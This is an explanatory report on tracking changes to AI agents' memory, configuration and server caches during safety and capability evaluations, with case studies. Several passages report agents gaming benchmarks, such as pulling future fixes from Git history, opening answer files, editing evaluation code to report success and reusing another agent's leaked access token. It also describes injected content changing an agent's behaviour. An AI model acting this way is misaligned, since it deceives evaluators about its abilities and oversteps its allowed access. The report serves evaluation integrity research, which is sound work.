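# Complete provenance of state changes in agent evaluation harnesses

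## What does it mean to record every change to an agent's state?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task over many steps, calling tools such as a web browser, a file editor or a command line. Many agents also keep notes between sessions, and some can change their own settings. Developers and outside evaluators test agents for safety, and the results depend on what the agent had stored when each test began and what it stored during the test. A complete provenance record of an agent's state shows, for every change to this stored data, what changed, who or what changed it, when, and which earlier data the new content came from.

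### Models, agents and tests

A language model takes in text and produces text. Its weights, the numbers set during training, normally stay the same while people use it, so it retains nothing between calls unless other software feeds earlier text back in. That software turns the model into an agent. It builds the prompt, runs the tool calls in the model's output, returns the results, and repeats until the task ends. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls this software the "agent harness" and uses "evaluation harness" for the software that sets the tasks, logs the steps and scores the results. The word "harness" can cover both, since either one may write to files that the agent later reads.

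An evaluation run is one attempt at one task. Evaluators repeat each task several times because a model's output varies between attempts. The transcript records a run's prompts, model outputs, tool calls and tool results, but it can differ from what happened. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends its transcript by announcing a successful booking, when the outcome that matters is whether the reservation exists in the database. In many safety tests, the evaluator plants an attack, such as a web page with hidden instructions, and reports the attack success rate. This is the share of runs in which the agent carries out the attack's intended harmful action.

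A chatbot that starts afresh with each conversation is fairly easy to test, because the evaluator can send the same prompt a hundred times and no reply affects the next one. A stateful agent is one whose later behaviour depends on memory, files or settings left by earlier steps or sessions, so its hundredth run may start from something the ninety-ninth left behind. Anthropic advises evaluators to start every run from a clean environment, because leftover files and cached data can make several runs fail for the same reason or can inflate the scores. That works for unrelated runs, but the evaluator may also want to find out whether something the agent stored on Monday leads it to do harm on Wednesday. Those sessions have to stay connected, and the evaluator has to know what passed between them.

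An agent's state is everything that can carry influence from one step to a later one, including stored memory, the contents of the prompt, files, settings and server caches. Configuration is the part of the state that sets how the agent runs, such as the model version, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the tools and the permissions. A write path is any way that memory or configuration can change, and an agent usually has several besides its memory tool.

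### The W3C PROV model

In the art world, provenance is the chain of a work's owners from its creator to the present. Computer scientists borrowed the word for information about how a digital object came to be in its current form (Chan, Pasquier and colleagues, *ProvMark*, 2019). In 2013, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, published PROV, a general vocabulary for such histories.

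*PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013) bases its vocabulary on entities, activities and agents. An entity is a physical, digital or conceptual thing with some fixed aspects, such as one version of a file. An activity, such as running a program, occurs over a period of time and acts upon or with entities. An agent bears some form of responsibility for an activity, for an entity's existence, or for what another agent does.

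Relations connect them, with names in the past tense because PROV describes only what has already happened. The relation *used* links an activity to an entity and marks when the use began, before which the entity could not have affected the activity. The relation *wasGeneratedBy* links a new entity to the activity that produced it and marks when the entity was complete and ready for use. The relation *wasDerivedFrom* links an entity to an earlier one that it transforms, updates or builds on.

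Saying that a result was derived from an input is a stronger claim than saying that an activity used the input and generated the result. Moreau and Missier give the example of a painter who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. The activity of painting used the paint and generated the picture, but few people would say the picture was derived from that paint. Similarly, when an AI agent reads a web page and then saves a note, a log can show the order of the two events without showing that the note came from the page.

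Moreau, Groth and colleagues (2015) acknowledge in *The Rationale of PROV* that "agent" has different meanings in different parts of computer science. For that reason, PROV defines an agent only by its responsibility for something, so a PROV agent can be a person, a company or a piece of software. *PROV-AGENT* (2025), a proposal for tracking AI agents inside larger workflows, builds on PROV's existing class for software that bears responsibility for activities.

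### One memory file, two changes

In an invented example, a user tells an assistant on Monday to ask before spending more than $100. The assistant calls its memory tool, which saves the instruction in a file called preferences.md. On Tuesday, during an unrelated task, the assistant downloads a script from a web page and runs it with a shell command. One line of the script does a search-and-replace across the whole working folder, which changes the limit in preferences.md to $1,000. On Wednesday the assistant reads the file and buys a $600 ticket without asking.

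In PROV's own notation, the history of the file looks like this (a dash stands for a value that the record leaves out):

```
used(memory_tool_call, user_message, -)
wasGeneratedBy(preferences_v1, memory_tool_call, 2026-11-02T09:15:00)
wasDerivedFrom(preferences_v1, user_message)

used(shell_command, preferences_v1, -)
used(shell_command, downloaded_script, -)
wasGeneratedBy(preferences_v2, shell_command, 2026-11-03T14:20:00)
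wasDerivedFrom(preferences_v2, preferences_v1)
wasDerivedFrom(preferences_v2, downloaded_script)
```

The record treats the one file on disk as two entities. Moreau and colleagues explain why with the example of a web page that first includes a claim and later drops it. If people acted on the claim, the provenance record has to point to the version that contained it for the history to make sense. PROV also permits a looser style, which its designers called "scruffy", where one name stands for the page or file through all its changes. A scruffy record could attribute preferences.md to the assistant, which would be true on all three days but wouldn't help explain Wednesday's purchase.

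The record could also name the responsible parties. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) shows how PROV associates each tool call with the AI agent that issued it and links that agent, through the relation *actedOnBehalfOf*, to the human who delegated the work. In the example, both changes lead back through the assistant to the same user, who asked for only one of them. They differ in their derivations. The $100 limit came from the user's message, and the $1,000 limit came partly from a stranger's script. Lineage is the part of provenance that links a piece of content to its sources.

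### Four ways for the record to fall short

Few harnesses would produce the eight lines above unless someone had designed them to. A harness that logs only calls to its memory tool would record Monday's change but miss Tuesday's. The transcript may well show that the assistant ran a script, but neither the command nor the script's output has to mention preferences.md. A reader could therefore go through every message between the model and its tools and still miss the edit. Chan and colleagues, who study software that records provenance at the operating-system level, write that such gaps can come from a bug, a wrong setting, a silent failure, or an inherent limit on what the recorder can observe. Using PROV doesn't prevent these gaps, because it supplies the words for describing a change but, as they point out, doesn't specify when a set of records counts as complete.

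A better harness might watch the file itself and log that preferences.md changed at 14:20 on Tuesday, but not what changed. The evaluator would know that Wednesday's session started from a different version of the file, but couldn't reconstruct what the assistant read. Correcting a spelling mistake and raising the spending limit tenfold would leave identical entries.

Suppose instead that the log holds the old text and the new text but not the source of the change. The evaluator can see that the limit rose to $1,000, but not whether the user had a change of heart, the assistant misread something, or an attacker wrote the script. Moreau and Missier allow such records in PROV, where the writer can state when an entity came into being without naming the activity that produced it. This makes sense for a general standard, since people often have only a partial history, but in a safety test it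 leaves open whether an attack worked.

Recording the source of a change is harder than recording its text, because a harness can observe only some of the links in an agent's history. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts these links by how they were established. The harness can log directly that a tool call used one file and produced another. Someone normally has to infer whether a particular input changed what the agent did, and support that inference by replaying the run without that input or by tracking the flow of data. The weakest links rest on the agent's own account, since a model can name a source that played no part in its answer or leave out a stored note that did.

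Finally, a log that was accurate when written may not stay accurate. If the log file sits in a folder that the assistant can write to, the same careless search-and-replace could change the log too, and a hostile script could delete the entry. Pasquier, Eyers and Bacon (2019) argue in *Personal Data and the Internet of Things* that an audit record is pointless if someone can delete it. Integrity, or assurance that nobody has altered or removed records since they were written, is still rare in this field. Wang and colleagues distinguish traces that are only logged from traces that are tamper-evident (any later change leaves a detectable sign) or attested. The descriptions of the agent-tracing systems they reviewed mention neither of the stronger kinds.

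These faults need different remedies. Locking the log doesn't help with a change that was never recorded, and an evaluator who finds no entry for Tuesday can't tell from the gap alone whether the harness missed the edit or something removed the entry later. The faults also need to be measured separately. The capture rate is the share of changes that appear in the record, and fidelity is the share of the necessary fields that each entry contains.

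### No record of a change, and no change

Suppose preferences.md changed on Tuesday, but the harness did not log the change. An evaluator who searches Tuesday's log entries on Thursday could wrongly conclude that the file did not change that day, and the log contains nothing that would reveal the mistake.

A statement missing from a database is false under the closed-world assumption, the traditional reading of a database, and unknown under the open-world assumption. *Machine Knowledge* (2020), a work on building large knowledge bases, illustrates the open-world assumption with a collection that lists 500 songs by Bob Dylan. If asked whether Dylan wrote the anthem of Vanuatu, the system must answer "maybe", even though that is absurd, because nobody has established that the list is complete. A change missing from an agent's log should likewise be treated as unknown until someone shows that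 the recorder covered every write path.

A PROV record doesn't by itself show whether it is complete. While the W3C group was still drafting the standard, Soiland-Reyes complained on its mailing list that a record describing the members of a collection did not indicate whether those were all the members or only some. He wanted to mark a list as partial while a process was still running and as complete once it was certain that nothing more would be added. An agent's memory store is such a collection. Single fields can be ambiguous too. Moreau and colleagues ask whether an omitted value means "unknown" or "none", and PROV's formal rules treat some omissions one way and some the other. An empty "source" field on a memory entry could mean that the text had no earlier source or that nobody recorded one.

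In *Evidence Coverage for Intent-Bound Execution*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) work out what would justify the stronger reading for records of actions that software carries out. They start from the point that every record a checker holds can be authentic even though the set is incomplete. To call the set complete, the checker needs an independent list of the records that were due and an acceptable record for each item on it. The list can't be compiled from the records that arrived, and a missing record doesn't prove that the event behind it never took place. If the checker can't establish which records were due, or can't tell whether one of them exists, the verdict is "unknown" rather than "complete".

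They also distinguish three kinds of absence that are easy to confuse. In the first, a search returned nothing, but the record may exist somewhere the search did not reach. In the second, the checker has good grounds for believing that the search covered every place the record could be, so the record is missing now. In the third, the record was always missing. This doesn't follow from the second, because a system that keeps logs for a week may have received the entry and later discarded it. For preferences.md, the checker therefore has to search the shell's logs as well as the memory tool's, and find out how long each one keeps its entries.

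Even then, the result covers only the records, not the file itself. Wu and colleagues state that their definition of completeness is relative to a declared list of what should be recorded. If the list covers memory-tool calls but omits shell commands, the log in the example is complete within its scope even though the spending limit has changed. A claim that nothing changed therefore needs separate evidence, such as snapshots of the whole state taken before and after a session. These can be copies or hashes (short fingerprints computed from the content). Matching snapshots show that the state was the same at the start and end of the session, but it may have changed in between.

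This distinction matters for safety figures because an attack success rate describes one model in one harness, starting from one state. An evaluator who believes the limit in the file is $100 will count Wednesday's purchase as disobedience, although the assistant followed the limit it read. Conversely, a note left over from an earlier run might warn the agent about the attack under test, and the evaluator would then credit the model with caution that came from the note. In either case the runs finish normally and the arithmetic is correct, so the evaluator has no reason to look again.

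## By which routes can an agent's memory and configuration change?

To judge whether a log is complete, an evaluator needs a list of the ways an agent's state can change. That list is much longer than the list of tools the model can call. For example, the script that raised the limit in preferences.md did so without calling the memory tool. The harness, background jobs, other agents, people and the company that hosts the model can also change what an agent remembers or how it runs.

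### Four stores and eight transfers

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) divides an agent's state into four stores. The working context is the prompt and the data that the inference server (the machine running the model) has computed from it. The session history is the full transcript of one run, which the harness keeps outside the prompt. The environment is whatever the agent acts on, such as files and running programs for a coding agent or browser sessions for a web agent. Persistent memory holds records that last from one run to the next.

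Eight transfers move content between these stores:

- Observation brings material from the environment, such as a tool result, into the working context.
- Context assembly loads rule files, tool descriptions and recalled memories into the prompt.
- Compaction replaces older parts of the working context with a shorter summary or placeholder.
- A memory write saves something from the current run to persistent memory.
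- Consolidation merges or rewrites entries in persistent memory.
- An action changes the environment.
- Rollback returns some or all of the stores to an earlier condition.
- Delegation passes a task and part of the state to a sub-agent, which has its own context.

A transfer can let in unchecked content, lose information when rewriting it (such as a user's instruction during compaction or a claim's source during consolidation), or restore only part of the state. In Shah and Kathrotia's own tests, records made at the transfers exposed many faults that a log of tool calls missed.

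Context assembly can change an agent's instructions even when nobody edits its instruction file. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads instruction files named CLAUDE.md at the start of each session. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, Claude Code collects these files from the working folder and the folders above it, so starting the agent one folder deeper can add instructions. A CLAUDE.md file can also import other files, such as the project's README, in which case any edit to the README changes the agent's instructions.

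The prompt can also contain less than the files do. Claude Code removes certain comments from a CLAUDE.md file before the model sees it. At the start of a session, it loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index file for the agent's own notes. A hash of a file on disk therefore doesn't establish what the model read. Claude Code also rereads the project's main CLAUDE.md from disk after compaction, so an edit made an hour earlier may not reach the model until then.

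Whether a store works as memory doesn't depend on its name. Leong (2026), in *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, ran agents through four sessions and wiped the conversation between sessions. The memory database and a collection of documents survived, as did a log of emails in the version that ran on local machines. The models had tools for reading old emails and for adding documents to the collection. In 5,040 runs, they read old emails in three and never added a document. Clearing only the memory database would still have left both routes open.

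### What starts a memory write

The question of who made a change to memory can have two answers. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, separate the trigger, which starts a write, from the write authority, which determines what the agent stores. They identify four channels into long-term memory:

| Channel | Trigger | Write authority |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction | An instruction to save something | The same instruction |
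| Standing policy in the system prompt | Any incoming content | The model's judgment of whether the content fits the policy |
| Compaction | A full context window or the end of a session | The compaction prompt and the model's summary |
| Experience to procedure | The course of a task, such as a new workflow or a recovery from an error | The model's judgment that the steps are worth reusing |

In the compaction channel, the harness saves a digest of the conversation to long-term memory when it shortens the prompt. In the last channel, the agent turns a completed task into a skill, a set of instructions it can load and follow later. Dash and colleagues classify writes by what started them rather than by what they contain, so they count a skill that a user asks for as an explicit instruction, which they call a direct write. In the other channels, the model infers what to store.

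The difference matters for preferences.md, where Monday's $100 limit came from an explicit instruction. Under a standing policy to save useful preferences, the assistant could have written the same line after a passing remark, or after reading a company's expense rules on a web page. The call to the memory tool could be identical each time, so a reader couldn't tell from a log of that call whether the user had asked for the rule.

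This classification covers only writes that involve the model. Dash and colleagues leave out stores shared by several users and anyone who can edit a store directly, so an evaluator has to add those routes.

### Routes around the agent's tools

When memory consists of ordinary files, any program that can write to a folder can change it. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a store that the agent sees as part of a file system and accesses with the same shell and code tools it uses for other work. The service keeps audit logs, but a harness that looks only for calls to a tool named "memory" would miss these changes. Claude Code's notes are also plain text files, which a user can edit or delete at any time.

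One remedy is to watch the file instead of the writer. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* documents hooks, commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set points. One hook runs when a chosen file changes on disk, whether the change came from the agent's editing tool, a script the agent ran, or a program outside Claude Code. That hook would have detected Tuesday's change to preferences.md. However, it watches only the files it is configured to watch, and the details it receives about a change are the file's path and whether the file was modified, created or deleted, which don't identify the writer. To learn why a file changed, an evaluator has to combine this signal with a record of what was running at the time.

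Hooks can change files as well as monitor them. Anthropic gives the example of a hook that corrects the line endings in a data file after every change, so the file on disk soon differs from what the agent wrote. A harness that records only the model's edit requests would miss the hook's correction, because the model didn't request it. Installing a plug-in or using a skill can add hooks, and a skill's hooks stay active for the rest of the session.

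Settings and permissions determine what an agent can do, though few people would call them memory. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) includes permissions, credentials, lists of unfinished tasks and the conditions for starting work in an agent's persistent state. A stored credential, for instance, can keep granting access after the user meant it to expire. Claude Code can run a hook when a local settings file changes, but it applies settings from a central server without running that hook. An administrator could therefore change a policy from the server during a test, and a log that relies on the hook would not record the change.

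Some changes begin while nobody is using the agent. Claude Code can schedule a prompt for later, so a user message in the transcript may not have come from a user at that moment. Anthropic also offers a background job, described in *Dreams*, that reads an agent's memory store and the transcripts of past sessions, then produces a new store with duplicates merged and outdated entries replaced. The job never modifies the old store, so a logger attached to that store would record no writes, even though the agent's memory changes when the new store replaces it.

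Other agents can also change an agent's memory, and these changes are easy to overlook because they appear in the other agents' logs. Suppose an evaluator runs several tests of Claude Code in parallel on one machine and gives each its own worktree, a separate working copy of the same code repository. By default, Claude Code still keeps one folder of notes for all the worktrees of a repository, so a note from one test could influence another unless the evaluator turns this memory off or moves it.

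Finally, the model itself can change. An evaluator requests a hosted model by name, and the provider decides which version and servers handle the request. Leong warns that the results for hosted models are tied to the version available during the tests and may not hold for later versions or different routing. The harness can log the name it requested and any version number it received, but only the provider can log changes to what runs under that name. The harness may also switch models itself. Claude Code does this when it resumes a session and restores the model used there, and it has a hook that reports such switches.

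### The inventory

The table lists these routes. A "tool-call log" here means a record of each call the model makes and its result.

| Write path | Who or what writes | What state changes | Where a logger would have to sit | What a tool-call log alone would miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | The harness, using outside content | Working context | Where results enter the prompt | Any trimming or reformatting of the result |
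| Context assembly | The harness | Working context | Where the harness builds the prompt | Which rules, memories and tool descriptions it loaded |
| Compaction | The harness, usually with a model | Working context; sometimes persistent memory | Before and after the rewrite | The whole change |
| Memory write | The agent, on instruction or by inference | Persistent memory | At the memory tool and the store | What triggered the write, and what the store really holds |
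| Consolidation | A model, often in a background job | Persistent memory | Inside the job and at the store | The whole change, if the job runs outside the session |
| Action | The agent | Environment | Around each tool and in the environment | Side effects absent from the tool's result |
| Rollback | The user, harness or framework | Any of the four stores | At every store, including the inference server | Which parts stayed as they were |
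| Delegation | The main agent and its sub-agents | Sub-agents' contexts, memory and files | In each sub-agent's session | Sub-agents' calls, if the log covers only the main agent |
| Shell command or script | A program the agent started | Memory, rule files, settings | At the file system | Which files the program changed |
| Skill, plug-in or hook | Its author or its code | Instructions, tools, automatic commands | At installation, loading and execution | Installation, and code that runs outside tool calls |
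| Settings and permissions | A user, administrator or policy server | Configuration | Where the harness applies settings | The whole change, unless a tool made it |
| Scheduled job | A timer | The prompt, then anything the agent can reach | At the scheduler | Why the turn began |
| Shared store | Another agent | Persistent memory | At the shared store | The other agent's writes |
| Human operator | A person with an editor or console | Memory, rule files, settings | At the file system or store | The whole change |
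| Hosted model | The provider | Model version and server settings | At the provider | The whole change |

The rows overlap, since a script can edit a settings file and a sub-agent can run the script. This helps the evaluator, because a logger at the shared destination can record a change even if another logger missed its start. But no single logger location covers every row. A file-system logger can't record a prompt in the harness's memory, and a logger in the harness can't record what happens on the provider's servers.

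### Rollbacks that restore part of the state

Rollback changes the most stores at once, but many systems roll back only part of the state. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts 12 systems by what they mainly restore. Five, including the agent-building framework LangGraph, restore what the framework manages, such as the conversation and task progress, but not the files the agent has edited. Four, including the coding agents Claude Code and Cline, restore project files but generally leave running programs and files elsewhere as they are. Three restore a whole sandbox, an isolated computing environment with its files and running programs. None of the 12 systems reverses effects on the outside world, such as sent emails.

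Restoring only part of an agent's state can combine pieces from different moments. Cline lets a user restore the files but keep the conversation, or the reverse. In the first case, the transcript describes edits that the files no longer contain. *DeltaBox* (2026) describes a sandbox system that addresses a similar mismatch between files and running programs. The coding agents SWE-agent and OpenHands use Git to reset a project's files, but a program that is still running may hold the pre-reset contents in memory.

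Anthropic warns that Claude Code's rewind function doesn't undo file changes made by shell commands or most edits by sub-agents, and that it normally misses changes from outside programs and other sessions. If the assistant in the example were Claude Code, rewinding Tuesday's session would normally leave the $1,000 limit in preferences.md. If the conversation were also restored to an earlier point, the model's context would no longer include the script that set the limit.

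More careful systems restore several parts together. *Belayer* (2026), a recovery system for training agents, restores the files, the running programs and the model's context from the same point in the run. *ChronoMem* (2026) saves a snapshot of the whole memory at every write, and a rollback makes later reads use an older snapshot. This changes the agent's memory without adding a new entry, so the log also has to record which snapshot was chosen.

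Checking that a restored state matches the original is difficult. *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026), which studies agents that operate graphical interfaces, saves a browser's memory and files and compares observations and task scores before and after restoring them. The paper acknowledges that passing these checks doesn't prove that the whole state is the same.

### Deleted text in the server's cache

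The inference server can keep state that appears in neither the transcript nor any file. As a model reads a prompt, it computes numbers called keys and values for each token (a word or piece of a word) and uses them to process later tokens. Many servers store these in a key/value (KV) cache to avoid recomputing them at the next step. If the application deletes part of the conversation but the server keeps the old cache, the deleted part can still affect the model's output.

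In *Aborted but Not Forgotten*, Zhang and Yang (2026) tested whether keeping a cache after deleting text from the transcript changes what an agent does. Their agent had to deliver a sensitive document, and its instructions authorized only the finance desk to receive it. Before the decision, the agent explored a branch containing text that named a different recipient. The application rejected the branch, deleted it from the transcript and asked the agent to finish. Zhang and Yang ran this last step with the old cache and with one rebuilt from the cleaned transcript. The new tokens sent to the model were identical, so any difference in outcome had to come from the cache.

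The test covered 63 cases: seven open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), three ways for the rejected text to arrive, and three strengths of wording. The agent sent the document to the wrong recipient in 25 cases with the old cache and in none with the rebuilt cache. The request did not contain the wrong recipient's name in any of the 63 cases.

Two further checks support the conclusion that the deleted words were responsible. When Zhang and Yang put the rejected text back into the prompt, the outcome matched the old-cache outcome in every case. When they replaced only the wrong recipient's name with neutral tokens of the same length before caching the branch, all 25 failures disappeared. Seven of the 25 failures came from text that merely stated a recipient, without giving a command.

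The figure of 25 in 63 depends on the models and wordings that Zhang and Yang chose, so it isn't an estimate of how often deployed agents fail this way. Two models failed in all nine of their cases and three failed in none. But the old cache still held the rejected branch in every case, including the 38 where the decision was right. Zhang and Yang express the condition for a complete rollback as K′ ≡ κ(L*), where L* is the transcript after the deletion, κ(L*) is the cache that this transcript alone would produce, and K′ is the cache the server holds. If this condition holds, the rejected branch can't affect the decision through the cache. An agent can decide correctly even when the condition isn't met, so an evaluator can't confirm a rollback from the agent's later good behavior.

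A framework's official rollback function didn't solve the problem. Zhang and Yang repeated the test on five of the models with LangGraph's function and confirmed that its saved state no longer contained the rejected text. The agent still chose the wrong recipient in 25 of 45 cases. LangGraph had restored the state it manages, but its guarantees don't cover the server's cache. Instructing the model to distrust rejected content reduced the failures from 25 to 14. Rebuilding the cache, cutting it back to the point before the branch, or restoring an earlier copy eliminated them.

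The problem arises only when an application keeps a session's cache after the rejection. Servers such as vLLM avoid it because they reuse cached data only for text that appears in the new request. Zhang and Yang list the hidden caches of commercial providers as unknown.

An accurate log of every prompt and tool call can still omit the text that changed a decision. Shah and Kathrotia propose linking each rollback record to the server's cache and session. If a commercial provider hides its cache, they suggest that the harness mark that part of the record as unobservable and resend the prompt without relying on stored server state.

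## Which evaluations have been misled by unnoticed state?

Developers and evaluators have documented several tests that went wrong because of state nobody had noticed. Some of this state was unrecorded, meaning it appeared in no log, as with the deleted text in the server's cache in Zhang and Yang's experiment. Some was unread: it was in the logs, but nobody looked until after the results were out. State can also be recorded but uncontrolled, meaning the evaluator let it differ from the conditions the result was supposed to describe. More logging helps only with unrecorded state. Someone has to read the logs to catch unread state, and the evaluator has to set uncontrolled state correctly before the run.

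### Three changes to Claude Code

In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code complained that its answers had got worse. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published that April, Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the model. The API, which other developers use to call the models directly, was unaffected. Although this failure occurred in a product rather than a published evaluation, it shows how much an agent can change while its model's name stays the same.

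On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, the setting for how much the model thinks before it acts, from high to medium. At high effort, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the interface seemed frozen. Anthropic's internal tests had found medium effort slightly less capable but much faster on most tasks. Anthropic explained the change in a message in the product, and most users kept the new default even after the setting was made easier to see. But many users said that Claude Code felt less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on April 7. Anthropic had recorded, tested and announced the change, but misjudged how much users would mind it.

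On March 26, Anthropic shipped a change to Claude Code meant to reduce the computation needed to resume an idle session. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation history, so the reasons for its previous edits and tool calls are available at each turn. After an hour without activity, the prompt is no longer in the server's cache and must be processed again in full. Anthropic therefore planned to clear the old reasoning once, when the user returned. Because of a bug, every request for the rest of the session included an instruction to keep only the latest block of reasoning, so the clearing happened on every turn. If the user sent a message while Claude was in the middle of using a tool, that message started a new turn, and the model lost even its reasoning about the current step. Users saw Claude forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. Anthropic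 fixed the bug on April 10.

In Shah and Kathrotia's scheme, this was a fault in context assembly. The code change was recorded, but there was almost no record of its effect on running sessions. A log of tool calls would have shown the odd choices but not their cause, and a saved copy of the conversation could still have contained reasoning that the model no longer received. To see the fault, an evaluator would have needed the exact prompt the model received on each turn.

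On April 16, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it added a line to Claude Code's system prompt to make the model less wordy. The line limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task required more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt to see what each one did, using a broader set of evaluations than before. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the line on April 20. The figure comes from a single evaluation, so it doesn't measure how much worse the product became for users.

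All three changes affected Opus 4.6. For someone who used that model with the default settings and installed each update at once, the configuration changed six times in under seven weeks:

| Period in 2026 | Default effort | Bug that kept clearing reasoning after an idle hour | Line limiting length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before March 4 | High | No | No |
| March 4–25 | Medium | No | No |
| March 26–April 6 | Medium | Yes | No |
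| April 7–9 | High | Yes | No |
| April 10–15 | High | No | No |
| April 16–19 | High | No | Yes |
| From April 20 | High | No | No |

An outside evaluator who tested "Opus 4.6 in Claude Code" during those weeks would also have needed to report the software version and effort setting for anyone to know which row the result belonged to.

Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first neither its evaluations nor its employees' use of the product reproduced the complaints. The changes reached different groups of users at different times, so together they looked like a general decline, and the early reports were hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. The reasoning bug appeared only in sessions that had sat idle for more than an hour, and a test that runs each task straight through never creates such a session. Human and automated code reviews missed the bug, as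 did several layers of automated tests. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One ran only on Anthropic's internal version. The other changed how Claude Code displays reasoning, which happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public build. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause.

Anthropic's internal results may all have been correct for the sessions it tested, but they didn't carry over to users, who paused for longer and often ran a different build. A safety result can fail in the same way. If an evaluator tests an agent that has its full reasoning history, while users get one that keeps losing it, the users' agent could take harmful actions more or less often than the evaluator measured. Anthropic's account covers the quality of the answers but not their safety.

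Anthropic had advised evaluators to test an agent that works roughly like the one in production. After the investigation, it promised to have more of its staff use the exact public build and to run a broad set of evaluations for each model on every change to Claude Code's system prompt. It also built tools that make prompt changes easier to review and audit.

The computing resources available to an agent are part of a test's configuration and can affect the agent's score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a difference of 6 percentage points between the best- and worst-resourced of otherwise identical set-ups on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line tasks. The top models on such leaderboards are often only a few points apart, so an evaluator who doesn't control computing resources could rank the models in the wrong order.

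### Solutions left in the repository

Git, the version-control tool most programmers use, stores a project's earlier versions alongside its current files, so an evaluator who restores the files between runs may leave the history in place. In some internal evaluations, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage on some tasks by examining the Git history from previous trials. Anyone could have inspected that history, so the fault was a failure to control what carried over between trials. Some scores partly reflected work from earlier trials, although each was supposed to measure a fresh attempt.

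SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark, gives an agent a real bug report from an open-source project and the code as it stood before the fix, then runs tests on the agent's repair. In some tasks, the repository still contained later commits, including the real fix. The maintainers had written code to hide these commits, but it missed some. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the shortcuts that can make a score overstate an agent's ability, and credits a 2025 report by Kahn, Kreuk and colleagues. The flaw went unnoticed partly because only more recent models seemed to exploit it. The maintainers have since patched it.

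SWE-bench hosts the logs of runs submitted to its leaderboard. The logs included the agents' use of the uncontrolled commits, but nobody had read that part of the record. After the discovery, outsiders could use the logs to assess how far the loophole had affected the results. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, cites this as a reason for evaluators to publish transcripts. Without the logs, they would have had to run the agents again.

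CAISI also learned from other evaluators' posted transcripts that its own configuration was unusual. It had been allowing internet access on SWE-bench Verified, a version of the benchmark with human-checked tasks, while the others did not, so its scores and theirs came from tests with different rules. The benchmark's documentation did not state a clear preferred setting. CAISI now runs its coding evaluations fully offline. For cybersecurity tests, it allows agents to install software packages and visit a list of approved sites.

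SWE-Bench Pro, a later benchmark of longer coding tasks, had the same weakness, according to *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (2026). Its repositories came with their full commit history, so an agent could list the commits with one Git command and display the official fix with another. Some models went to the right commit after hardly any exploration. The test environment also contained answer files, and the model GLM-5.2 opened such files in 103 tasks. After the evaluators added controls against these shortcuts, that number fell to zero.

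Cursor, a company that makes AI coding software, examined benchmark runs by Claude Opus 4.8 Max in 2026. In 9% of them, the model extracted the future fix from the Git history. In 57%, it found the fix on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word. These figures don't measure how much the score rose, since the model might have solved some of the tasks unaided. Cursor then reran the tests in a stricter harness that removes the history and limits network access.

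Deleting the history doesn't remove every clue. One task in Cursor's review used a 2019 bug in the program jq. The agent tried to reproduce the bug with the installed copy of jq, but the system image was newer than the fix, so the agent could learn from that copy that someone had already solved the problem. Leftover state can also lie outside the test environment. According to OpenAI, in a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), GPT-5.6 Sol reused a GitHub access token that another lab's agent had left in public view.

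### Errors in the logs of τ-Bench

State can lower a score as well as raise it, and a lowered score is unlikely to make anyone suspect cheating and check. Kirgis and colleagues read hundreds of agent logs from well-known benchmarks and compared what they found with reports from safety organizations. In one case they cite, researchers at Transluce, an AI research organization, raised performance on a cybersecurity test by 10% by installing Python packages that were missing from the agent's environment. Some agents had instead raised their scores by editing the evaluation code to report success whatever they did, and neither problem is visible in a pass-or-fail score.

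Their own case study used τ-Bench Airline, which tests agents as customer service staff. A second model plays the customer, while the agent under test has to follow a policy document and look up or change bookings in a database. Kirgis and colleagues examined 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on all 50 tasks. They used a strict measure called pass^5, which estimates how often an agent would succeed at the same task five times out of five. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs of a task, its result for that task is

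C(c, 5) / C(n, 5)

where C(n, 5) is the number of ways to choose five runs from n. The overall score is the average across tasks. An agent that succeeds in eight of ten runs gets 56/252, or about 22%, for that task.

Kirgis and colleagues first looked for tasks that almost every agent failed and for tasks on which the more capable agents did relatively worse, since both patterns suggest a broken task. They then gave the full logs and the expected answers to two language models acting as judges, and checked the judges' verdicts by hand. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the expected answer conflicted with the airline policy the agent was told to follow. In eight, the instructions for the simulated customer were ambiguous. The remaining eight had errors in the database, the tools or the grading.

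Only this last group involves state in the sense used here, and two of the eight were purely grading errors. In one task, the flight date in the customer's reservation conflicted with the date in the flight database. In another, the tool for upgrading a passenger's cabin changed only the price, so an agent could call it correctly and still leave the booking in the wrong state. The logs contained the data needed to spot these faults, but nobody had read it.

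When Kirgis and colleagues excluded the 25 faulty tasks, the average pass^5 rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. They conclude that the original benchmark had understated the agents' ability by nearly half. The two averages imply that the agents scored only about 1.6% on the faulty tasks, which made up half of the test. The 40.0% average covers only the remaining tasks, so it doesn't predict what the agents would score if someone repaired the other 25.

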